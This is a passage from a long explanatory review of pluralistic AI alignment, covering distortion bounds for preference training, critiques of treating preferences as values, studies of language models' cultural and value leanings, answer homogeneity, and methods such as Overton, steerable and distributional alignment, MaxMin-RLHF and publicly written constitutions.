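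In their model, each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between pairs by their own Bradley–Terry formula. A number s, for sharpness, determines how reliably they pick the answer they value more. Someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if s is 1, and 99 per cent of the time if s is 5. When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

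(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

however many people take part. For RLHF without a penalty, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most the square of this number.

| Sharpness, s | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Oddly, the guarantee gets worse as people become more reliable. People who sometimes choose inconsistently reveal something about how strongly they feel, because they are more consistent when they care more. Perfectly reliable people always pick the answer they think is better, even if only slightly, so their choices don't show how much they care. The proof uses a small minority who value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, and a large majority who value that answer at 0 and all others very slightly. With the right group sizes, every comparison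 between answers is a tie, and no method can tell which answer the minority needs.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It uses no rewards and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the example with three summaries, it would choose the short one. But it protects the minority no better than RLHF does. In the 80–20 case, without a penalty, it gives answer A every time.

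RLHF can do far worse when a limit keeps the assistant close to its starting version. Suppose most readers value a certain bestseller at 1, a thriller at 0.1 and a technical manual at 0, while one reader in 2,000 values only the manual. The bestseller appears in comparisons 10,000 times as often as either of the other books, but the starting version almost never recommends it, and training can't move the assistant far enough to change that. When s is 10, the thriller beats the bestseller about 4 times in 10,000, and the manual beats it about 5 times in 10,000 because of the few readers who value the manual. The manual therefore gets a higher reward than the thriller, and training shifts recommendations towards it, even though the thriller is worth 200 times as much to the average reader.

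The example follows a construction by Gölz and colleagues, who prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with s. Their construction relies on a huge mismatch between the answers people compare and those the assistant is likely to give. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. If the comparisons come from the starting version's own answers, RLHF with a cap on rewards achieves the best possible distortion up to a constant factor. The paper concludes that RLHF does not usually break down only because users differ. This is a substantial reply to the most alarming results, and it gives developers a practical reason to collect comparisons between answers from the model they are about to train.

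All these figures are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's actual ratings of four coffees and simulated one choice per person. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28, and a method that accounted for group membership reduced it to 1.08. Four coffees are a very simple case, and people's differences over moral or religious questions may be larger.

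Low distortion also doesn't mean that an assistant serves everyone. Distortion compares averages, so an assistant could have a perfect score of 1 and never give a useful answer to readers of Tigrinya, as long as the majority's gains outweighed their losses. Gölz and colleagues describe good average results as a minimal requirement for pluralistic alignment.

### Are preferences values?

Some critics think preferences are the wrong thing to count, so better ways of counting them would not satisfy these critics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a preference carries very little information, because it ranks one option above another without giving a reason. People usually form a preference by applying richer concepts, such as honesty, beauty or health, and then weighing them against each other.

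The reasons behind a preference matter when a system has to predict a new choice. Suppose two readers turn down a long, violent thriller, one because of the length and the other because of the violence. Their recorded preferences are identical, but if the assistant then offers them a short violent novel and a long gentle one, they will choose differently. More comparisons could tell these two readers apart, but they can't distinguish every possible reason, and an assistant that answers open-ended questions constantly has to handle new situations.

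Leaving out ill-informed preferences requires a standard other than preference. The preference-satisfaction theory of value already had this problem. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) raises the same objection to economists who exclude choices made under addiction, and adds that such fixes can only remove distorted preferences.

What a rating means also depends on what question the raters thought they were answering. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could reproduce copyrighted stories, and most saying yes. Those answers are good evidence of what people would enjoy, but poor evidence of what they think a chatbot should do once they consider the writers. Taking the majority view is even riskier when people judge harm. If eighty raters don't recognise an antisemitic phrase and twenty do, the result mainly reflects how many raters missed it.

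The best-known argument for adding preferences together is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person, and the AI system, satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and has the same beliefs about what is likely to happen. Suppose also that the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Harsanyi proved that the system must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the premises, partly because people's preferences may be incomplete. Even if the premises hold, the theorem doesn't justify RLHF as developers practise it. A Borda count of votes isn't a sum of utilities, and in reward models with shared features it may not even respect unanimity.

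Alignment researchers have mostly ignored the distinction between preferences and values. Of the 94 papers Smart and colleagues reviewed, 79 per cent did not define values, 82 per cent used preferences in their place, 87 per cent relied on maximising utility, and 91 per cent named no particular group of people whose values they meant. OpenAI's influential paper on training GPT-3 with human feedback did name a group. It describes matching the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

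The papers date from 2016 to 2024, so they don't show what researchers do now. But RLHF is still current, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that all the leading labs use it. The figure for utility maximisation is also less surprising than it seems, because training a model to raise a reward maximises utility by design.

Some classifications were hard to make. The annotators agreed only 54 per cent of the time on whether a paper assumed value monism or pluralism, with an average kappa of 0.22 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). They agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values, but the average kappa was about the same, so the figure of 79 per cent is less exact than it looks. They agreed at least 80 per cent of the time on whose values a paper meant.

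Smart and colleagues write that anyone who optimises preferences is committed to a monist view of values. That doesn't follow, because a pluralist who can rank every option can also represent that ranking by giving each option a single number. Many engineers who fit a reward model have probably taken no position on monism.

### The practical case for preferences

Training on preferences has remained popular largely because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to define one. Halpern and colleagues give this as the main reason developers moved from written specifications to comparisons, and note that the method has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree.

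An alternative is to train a model on written principles, as Constitutional AI does, which lets people read and dispute the standards. But somebody still has to choose the principles, and Halpern and colleagues point out that this choice raises the problem of combining people's views again. A rule such as "be helpful and respectful" also doesn't settle whether to include the line about Somali and Tigrinya.

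Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single learned reward can be appropriate for a limited system in settings where they think people readily trade off their values, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework. They also observe that raters in RLHF typically judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than reporting what they personally want. On this view, the ratings are evidence about a standard for good assistants, and it is a mistake to treat the ratings themselves as the aim.

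That is a better description of what developers do, and it changes how they should treat disagreement. Each of the 100 readers has an equal claim to be counted if the aim is to satisfy preferences. But if developers want to find out whether an answer helps the people who use the library, they have good reason to ask the twenty who read Somali or Tigrinya before deleting the line, because those readers know something about answer B that the other eighty don't.

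## Do current models reflect the range of human cultures and values?

In theory, when readers split 80–20 between two answers, preference training can produce an assistant that gives the majority's answer almost every time. Testing whether this happens in real models requires measuring people as well as models, because a model that always gives the same answer loses very little if nearly all readers want that answer.

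### How far people differ

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) to record disagreements that most preference data leave out. They asked 1,500 people about their backgrounds and how they wanted AI systems to behave. The participants then held 8,011 conversations with various language models, many on controversial subjects, and gave the replies 68,371 scores. The dataset links each score to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can recalculate the results for different groups. Kirk and colleagues found that the models' ranking depended partly on who rated them. All the participants spoke English. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) notes that they came from 75 countries, but that over 40 per cent were from the United States or Britain.

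*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models directly. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as travel questions, and chose between answers that favoured different values. Most of the answers differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs in many countries. The first dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular and rational ones. The second runs from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression, which includes personal autonomy and tolerance.

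People's scores clustered around the middle, but in every country a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four corners. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models, and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers favoured. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Fifty-nine per cent of people were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any of the models.

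Some of the variation among people is due to chance, because each participant saw only about seven requests per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the three prepared answers would typically score about 0.15 from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale. The main analysis also excludes cases where people preferred a fourth option, an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model, although those people may have been content with what models already offer. Neither point explains why all 21 models ended up in the same corner.

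The same project produced the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 people from the five countries made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can tell a divided public from a single person with unusual tastes. PRISM has only one person per prompt. Neither dataset would help the library much with its readers of Somali or Tigrinya, since PRISM is almost entirely in English and Community Alignment adds only French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

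### Models on a map of world values

In 2024, Tao and colleagues asked five GPT models ten questions from the World Values Survey. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all five gave answers close to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models which country to answer for brought their answers closer to the survey results for 71 to 81 per cent of countries.

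Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with 12 models, many of them small or old. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten were in the self-expressive half, including four developed in China. On the other dimension, six were secular and four traditional. The lean towards self-expression is therefore better established than the lean towards secular values.

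Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four newer models: Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. They asked each model what share of a population would give each answer, and compared the results with surveys in 40 countries. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' average errors were between 0.49 and 0.62 units on the study's map. Using the global average for every country, which is the centre of the map, would have given a smaller average error of 0.40.

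Naming the country reduced the error to between 0.15 and 0.24, which is a good result. Daryani and colleagues also found that models' portraits of different countries clearly clustered near the middle of the scale in only three of eight tests, whereas *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) had earlier found such clustering on most scales. Accuracy still varied a lot by country, from an average error of 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand.

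The models were worse at describing change. Their answers best matched surveys that were, on average, 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7 years (Claude) older than the latest one. These figures probably exaggerate the delay, because no survey is newer than the latest and random error can therefore only make a model look out of date. The other evidence is stronger. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced between 45 and 68 per cent of the movement. In six others, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe, values had moved one way and then turned back. Four models were tested on these six countries, and they reproduced the reversal in four of the 24 cases.

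How a prompt mentions a country also matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to four models in seven languages. They measured the gap between each model's answer and those of the people surveyed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each kind of prompt narrowed the gap, compared with asking the plain question in English. A negative number means the gap widened.

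| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | −0.005 | −0.010 | +0.012 | −0.034 |
| "The user is from this country" | +0.007 | +0.018 | +0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as a person from this country" | +0.031 | +0.019 | +0.059 | +0.020 |
| "Predict how a person from this country would answer" | +0.073 | +0.019 | +0.075 | +0.034 |

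Three of the four models did best when asked for a prediction, so they evidently have information about other countries that they don't use by default. It is less clear whether they should use it, because someone who mentions being from Egypt hasn't asked for the typical Egyptian opinion.

Even the best prompt left most of the gap. GPT-5.4's fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Some gap is unavoidable because a single answer cannot match a divided country. If half the population says yes and half says no, either answer is off by 0.5. Daryani and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for percentages, which may be one reason their models look more accurate.

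### How reliable are the tests?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that many such results depend on how researchers ask the question. They gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the variation between the 15 countries in their data (a standard deviation of 0.114).

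In another test, they looked at an earlier finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o preferred one country's citizens when a four-point scale forced it to choose. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

Khan and colleagues also found that a model's agreement with a country on a few dimensions of culture was a poor predictor of its agreement on the rest. The same was true of the data from people, so the problem lies as much in summarising a culture in a few dimensions as in the models.

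Nguyen and Ahmad measured instability for each model and question by adding up how much the answers varied across repeated runs and across rewordings, then dividing by how much the 12 models differed from one another. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42 per cent. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on their map, comparable to the distance between countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings.

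These are strong reasons to distrust a claim that one model is closer to Sweden and another to Spain, but weaker reasons to doubt that models share a lean towards self-expression. If all models gave similar answers, they would differ very little from one another, which would raise the ratio however far those answers were from most people's. Zhang and colleagues also found the shared lean without using survey questions, in models' ordinary replies to everyday requests.

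Even a model that consistently matched a national average could misrepresent groups within the country. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of a country with two equally large groups. In one, 80 per cent of people prefer option A, and in the other 20 per cent do. A model that swaps these figures still correctly predicts 50 per cent support overall, but its estimate for each group is wrong by 60 percentage points.

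### Similar words and steady judgements

Surveys test only opinions, but models could also be uniform in what they write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer. They gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and used software to score how similar two replies were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. For 25 leading models, replies from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Replies from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Most of the models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

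Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, respond that any two sensible answers to the same request will score as similar on this measure. They compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that 20 to 32 per cent also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than a comparison with unrelated texts suggests.

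Nobody has measured how much people's answers to the same requests would vary, and this is the larger gap in the evidence. Of 750 metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The researchers tried a small pilot with human writers but abandoned it because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions.

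An experiment with human writers gives more direct evidence that AI can make people's work more alike. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about cultural topics, half of them with an AI tool that suggested how to continue. Indian participants who used the tool wrote in styles closer to American ones than Indians who wrote unaided. This comparison gives evidence that the suggestions caused the difference, which a survey of models cannot do. But it was a single experiment with short texts, and it doesn't show whether people keep the new style when they write without the tool.

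Uniformity could matter more in medical advice. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, and gave them to 12 models and 25 physicians based in the United States. In one case, a patient in a psychiatric crisis can be held against their will or allowed to leave. Each option promotes or violates some of four values: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The researchers inferred priorities from the choices with the formula

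ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

Here p is the probability of choosing the first option. An option scores +1 for a value it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 otherwise, and each Δ is the first option's score on a value minus the second's. The weights, w, are the priorities to be estimated. Suppose the first option promotes only autonomy and the second promotes only the patient's good. A doctor with weights of 1.5 for autonomy and 0.5 for the patient's good would choose the first option about 73 per cent of the time.

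The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70 per cent of them chose the same option. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of cases, and models were no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians. This comparison is slightly unfair because each physician answered only once, and might be just as consistent if shown the same case ten times.

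The estimated priorities were more reassuring, because they varied considerably between models and most fell within the range of the physicians'. The estimates depend on judgements about which option promotes which value, and physicians who repeated that labelling agreed with each other only 59 per cent of the time. Even so, the result suggests that a single model advising very large numbers of patients is a greater danger than any one model's priorities. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can ask another doctor, but a second opinion from the same model will usually match the first. The physicians all worked in one country, so the study provides little evidence about patients elsewhere.

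### Where the lean comes from

Four explanations are common: the text that models learn from, preference training, the language of the prompt, and the choices companies make when they turn a model into a product. Their effects are hard to separate because most studies compare finished models that differ in several of these ways at once.

The language of the prompt is the easiest factor to test because researchers can change it without changing the model. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each combination, a model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, and a statistical classifier placed the neutral passages on a scale between the two sides. Only 12 per cent of the variation in where they fell was systematic. The rest came from differences between prompts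 in the same language on the same topic. Language accounted for 62 per cent of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12 per cent, so language explains about 7 per cent of the total.

Prompting a model in another language also does not reliably make its answers reflect the values of that language's speakers. Amayuelas and colleagues found that answers matched cultural values no better than chance, and that no language produced more conservative answers on every topic. In the table above, asking in the local language moved three of the four models slightly further from the people who speak it. But a study of older models, summarised in *Measuring the Machine* (2026), found closer agreement when researchers used a culture's main language and the model had been trained on suitable text. Zhang and colleagues also found a weaker lean in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English,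 and some models shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

Tao and colleagues blamed the training text, which is mostly English. If they were right, models trained on other text should lean differently. Nguyen and Ahmad found that three Qwen models, trained heavily on Chinese, were still on the self-expressive side. They couldn't place AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, on the map because it refused to answer the question about national pride. These results count against a simple version of the explanation but don't refute it, because the researchers asked every question in English and the models differ in many ways besides their training text. A clean test would compare models that differ only in their training text.

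Missing knowledge is not the whole problem, because the models Zhang and colleagues tested could produce traditional answers but rarely did so unless asked for diverse values. When the researchers drew four separate answers from a model, only 15 per cent of the sets contained a traditional one. When they asked for four answers "that represent diverse values", without naming any values, 60 per cent did.

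This habit limits what preference training can teach, because raters can't choose an answer they don't see. Zhang and colleagues trained models towards each end of the two dimensions, changing only how they produced the candidate answers. With ordinary candidates, including those PRISM's participants saw, the trained models beat the originals only slightly more often than chance. With deliberately varied candidates, they won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The reward models that guide training may also handle disagreement badly. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer, and found that reward models matched human ratings less well when the judges disagreed.

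The PLURAL project separates the training method from the data. Agarwal and colleagues started with interviews of nationally representative samples in 92 countries. They selected 2,000 respondents from 20 countries and used language models to turn their answers into about 500,000 examples. Each example has a request, a reply the respondent would probably prefer, and one they would probably reject. The team trained separate versions of a small Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

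The training partly worked. The distance between the models' values and an independent set of national scores fell by 15.7 per cent for Japan and 27.7 per cent for India, with the other three countries in between. In 66 per cent of cases, people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained model's answers more typical of their country than the original model's, although the result for Brazil alone could have been chance. But the five versions remained far more alike than the five countries. Training on preferences preserved only about 18 per cent of the variation between countries, while training the model to imitate the preferred replies preserved 30 per cent. So preference training does seem to flatten differences, but most of that flattening also occurred with imitation training.

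One dimension, equality between men and women, barely changed. Agarwal and colleagues suspect a conflict with the models' existing safety training. Some of the people surveyed think that men have more right to a job than women, and PLURAL includes examples that defend this view. A developer who refuses to teach it deliberately makes the model less representative, and many people in the countries surveyed would agree with the developer.

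Companies also write instructions that a model receives before the user types anything, and decide which subjects it should avoid. Experiments show that these choices can matter. Changing only the tone moved models across Nguyen and Ahmad's map, and Llama 3.1 refused to say whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable, however Nguyen and Ahmad worded the question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for unexpected imagery reduced the share of metaphors built on the most common idea from 48 to about 35 per cent, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. Increasing the randomness of a model's word choices, which a company can do with one setting, did not reliably widen the range of values in Zhang and colleagues' tests. None of these studies compared a commercial chatbot with the same model without its company's instructions, so the effect of product choices on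 ordinary users is the least understood of the four.

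## Can an AI system be designed for people with different values?

Developers who don't want an assistant to give everyone the majority's answer have to decide what it should do when people disagree. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three possible aims in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, and most later work on the subject uses their terms.

### One question, three kinds of answer

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the aims by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose half the residents want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 per cent want no change.

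An assistant with the Overton aim sets out all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable assistant answers from a specified perspective, such as one that gives priority to people with limited mobility. A distributional assistant gives one position at a time, but over many conversations it gives the three positions 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time.

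Each aim suits a different use. Someone who wants advice will usually learn most from the Overton answer. Steering suits a writing tool that has to adapt to its user, and matching a distribution helps a researcher who wants to test a survey before paying to run it.

The aims can also conflict. A resident who asks the distributional assistant only once hears one position, and has a one in five chance of hearing only the case for leaving the streets alone. A view that 2 per cent of residents hold would be missing from ten such answers about 82 per cent of the time, while an Overton assistant should include it every time if it is reasonable. But the Overton assistant would fail a test of whether its answers match the distribution of residents' views, because hardly any resident would answer a survey with all three positions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* accepts that a single model may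 be unable to satisfy every aim.

Covering many views is also different from sounding neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality. A cautious, moderate answer can seem neutral but leave out most of the views people hold.

Researchers have tested the Overton aim least. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026, and 29 of them both stated an aim and measured it against real people. They found 18 cases of the distributional aim, 16 of the steerable aim and 4 of the Overton aim, counting a work more than once if it covered several aims or kinds of group. None of the four Overton cases looked at the range of views within a particular country or subgroup, so a library checking whether an assistant covers the disagreements among its Somali readers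 would find no precedent in that sample.

### Training for each aim

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train a model to list several perspectives on a question and then summarise them. Software pairs each listed perspective with at most one from a reference set, so repeating a perspective earns nothing extra. The reward adds the share of reference perspectives covered, the share of listed perspectives that are distinct, and a small bonus for the right format. For example, an answer that matches three of five reference perspectives gets 0.6 for coverage before weighting. Training still maximises a single number, so a reward of this kind can produce varied answers if variety is part of what it measures.

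A model with 3 billion parameters scored 27 out of 100 for expressing the reference perspectives when the researchers only asked it for several views, and 47 after training. It also beat an OpenAI model nearly seven times its size. However, a language model wrote the perspectives in the original dataset, and people then reviewed them. The researchers used another model to add perspectives until every situation had at least five. The score therefore partly measures agreement with a list that language models wrote, and that list would include at least five perspectives even for a question on which people hold only two views.

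*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) addresses the steerable aim by telling a model which values to express and how strongly. Strength is hard to measure. When several models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, they disagreed in 48 per cent of cases about whether a text supported or opposed a value. Asking them to rank texts against each other reduced this to 29 per cent. In tests of ten models, control was uneven, and a strongly stated value tended to dominate the others in the same instruction. Value profiles helped models predict how people would answer surveys, with one model's accuracy for religious groups rising from 44.5 to 57.4 per cent.

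A model can also give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Two library assistants might extend the same loans, one because the borrowers return books on time and the other because of where the borrowers live. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one type of organisational decision, models were about equally accurate even though they differed greatly in how well their reasoning matched the organisation's policy. A test of steering that checks only answers could miss such differences in reasoning until an unusual case came up.

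Matching a distribution calls for imitation. The trainer penalises the model by −ln q whenever a person gives an answer to which the model had assigned probability q. If people give each answer with probability p, the average penalty is

−Σ p ln q

which is smallest when q equals p for every answer. In the example of the streets, it is 1.03 for a model that assigns 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and 1.55 for one that assigns 90 per cent to the most popular position and 5 per cent to each of the others. Training that maximises a reward has the opposite tendency, as the library's 80–20 vote showed.

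Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, trained models to match the distribution of answers in data from more than 40 sources where several answers are valid, such as opinion surveys, people's ratings and random draws. They compared the tuned models with pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, across 21 combinations of model and new dataset. The tuned models matched the target distribution better in 10 cases, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. Versions that developers had tuned to follow instructions did worse than the pretrained models in 20 of the 21 cases. This supports the suspicion that ordinary training for chat narrows the range of answers a model gives.

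However, the spectrum-tuned models did worse than the instruction-tuned ones on general tests and often ignored requirements such as a word limit. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need separate models for the two kinds of work. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) found other drawbacks in a very small model. Training it on American opinion surveys reduced its average distance from people's answers from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it had not seen, but the improvement carried over only to related topics. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its creative abilities.

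Developers can also preserve disagreement with a much simpler change to their data. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (Kotalawala and Jayatilleke, 2026) used 366 Indonesian dilemmas, each with votes from five citizens. Training on all five votes instead of the majority's choice raised accuracy from 65.1 to 68.9 per cent.

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) attempts all three aims. It selects the six values most relevant to a question from a pool of 31. For each value, it shifts a model's internal activity in a direction associated with that value and has the model write a comment. Another model then summarises the comments, uses the one that fits the requested perspective, or converts them into percentages. On a general set of tests, using an old model, the system covered 30 per cent of the relevant values and followed the requested perspective 37 per cent of the time. Its distance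 from people's distribution of answers was 0.25, where 0 is a perfect match. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, scored 22 per cent, 34 per cent and 0.56. This is clear progress, but *VISPA* still misses 70 per cent of the relevant values, which leaves it far from the Overton aim.

### Training for the worst-off group

Sometimes an assistant has to give everyone the same answer. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose choosing it for the group that it would serve worst. The method has two stages:

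1. The system starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices, retrains each model on its own users, and repeats until the groups settle.
2. At each step of training, it finds the group whose reward is currently lowest and adjusts the assistant to raise that group's reward.

They also prove that a single reward model must cause a loss to some groups. The loss to a group is at least a constant times ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how much its preferences stand out. This minimum loss depends more on how unusual a group's preferences are than on how small the group is. Shrinking a group from 20 to 5 per cent of the population raises 1 − η only from 0.80 to 0.95, while doubling ε doubles the minimum loss.

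In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated users with contrasting preferences, and the researchers trained a model for each of three pairs of groups. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's. In the 10:1 column, the first group had ten times as many users as the second.

| Groups | One reward, 10:1 | One reward, 1:1 | MaxMin |
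|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, first group | 55.1% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| Pair 1, second group | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Pair 2, first group | 54.0% | 53.7% | 54.5% |
| Pair 2, second group | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Pair 3, first group | 56.0% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Pair 3, second group | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

MaxMin did best for the second group in every pair. For the first group, it beat both single-reward models in the table, but in each pair a single-reward model trained on a 2:1 or 6:1 mixture did better by about one point at most. Protecting the minority therefore reduced the majority's results very little here. But the MaxMin reward models learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the middle column is the fairer comparison, and MaxMin's advantage there is much smaller. With only 50 test prompts, chance could account for several points. It also helps that some preferences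 are compatible. In a smaller experiment, 80 per cent of users wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both.

A deeper difficulty is deciding who is worst off. In the earlier library example, a line about Somali and Tigrinya copies annoys each of eighty readers by one point and benefits each of the other twenty by ten. MaxMin leaves the line out if rewards are measured from the answer without it, because adding it puts the majority at −1. MaxMin adds the line if rewards are measured from each group's favourite answer, because leaving it out puts the minority at −10, while adding it puts the majority at −1. People's choices can't settle which starting point is right, because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between rewards. Adding five points to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it can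 change which group the system tries to help.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* describes a family of rules that runs from the plain average to MaxMin, which considers only the lowest score. These rules use the same power formula as the means in the discussion of intelligence scores. A developer could choose a rule between these two, giving extra weight to people who do badly without letting one small group determine every answer.

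### Writing the values down

Constitutional AI relies on written principles that people can read and dispute, so developers can also ask the public to write them.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI and recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool for large discussions, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and off-topic statements, which left 275.

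Polis grouped the participants by how they voted and found two clusters. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two clusters' rates of agreement. Suppose one cluster is twice as large as the other, and 98 per cent of the larger and 40 per cent of the smaller agree with a statement. The statement has 79 per cent support overall but scores 0.39, well below the cut-off of about 0.72. The rule therefore protects a large minority better than a majority vote would.

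This scoring method does much less for a small minority. If a religious minority makes up 3 per cent of participants, falls within the smaller cluster and rejects a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement still scores 0.91. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* correctly describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's principles and the other Anthropic's own. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, and the two models were nearly equal in knowledge and mathematics.

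The public's model was also slightly less representative of American political opinion, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it more often declined to give opinions. People who have political opinions can still want a chatbot to stay out of politics. A developer who trained a model to match these people's opinions would have gone against what they asked for.

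In the experiment, the model had no instructions for handling conflicts between principles, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed the principles. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that researchers had still not investigated how far a model obeys a particular principle in its constitution.

Anthropic rewrote its constitution for Claude in January 2026, and it now consists mostly of explanations instead of short rules. Under it, Claude should act, where possible, in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, help people on their own terms, and be wary of reducing the world's diversity. On divisive political subjects, Claude should normally present the main views fairly and withhold its own, but speak plainly when the evidence is clear. This approach is closest to the Overton aim, with some steering.

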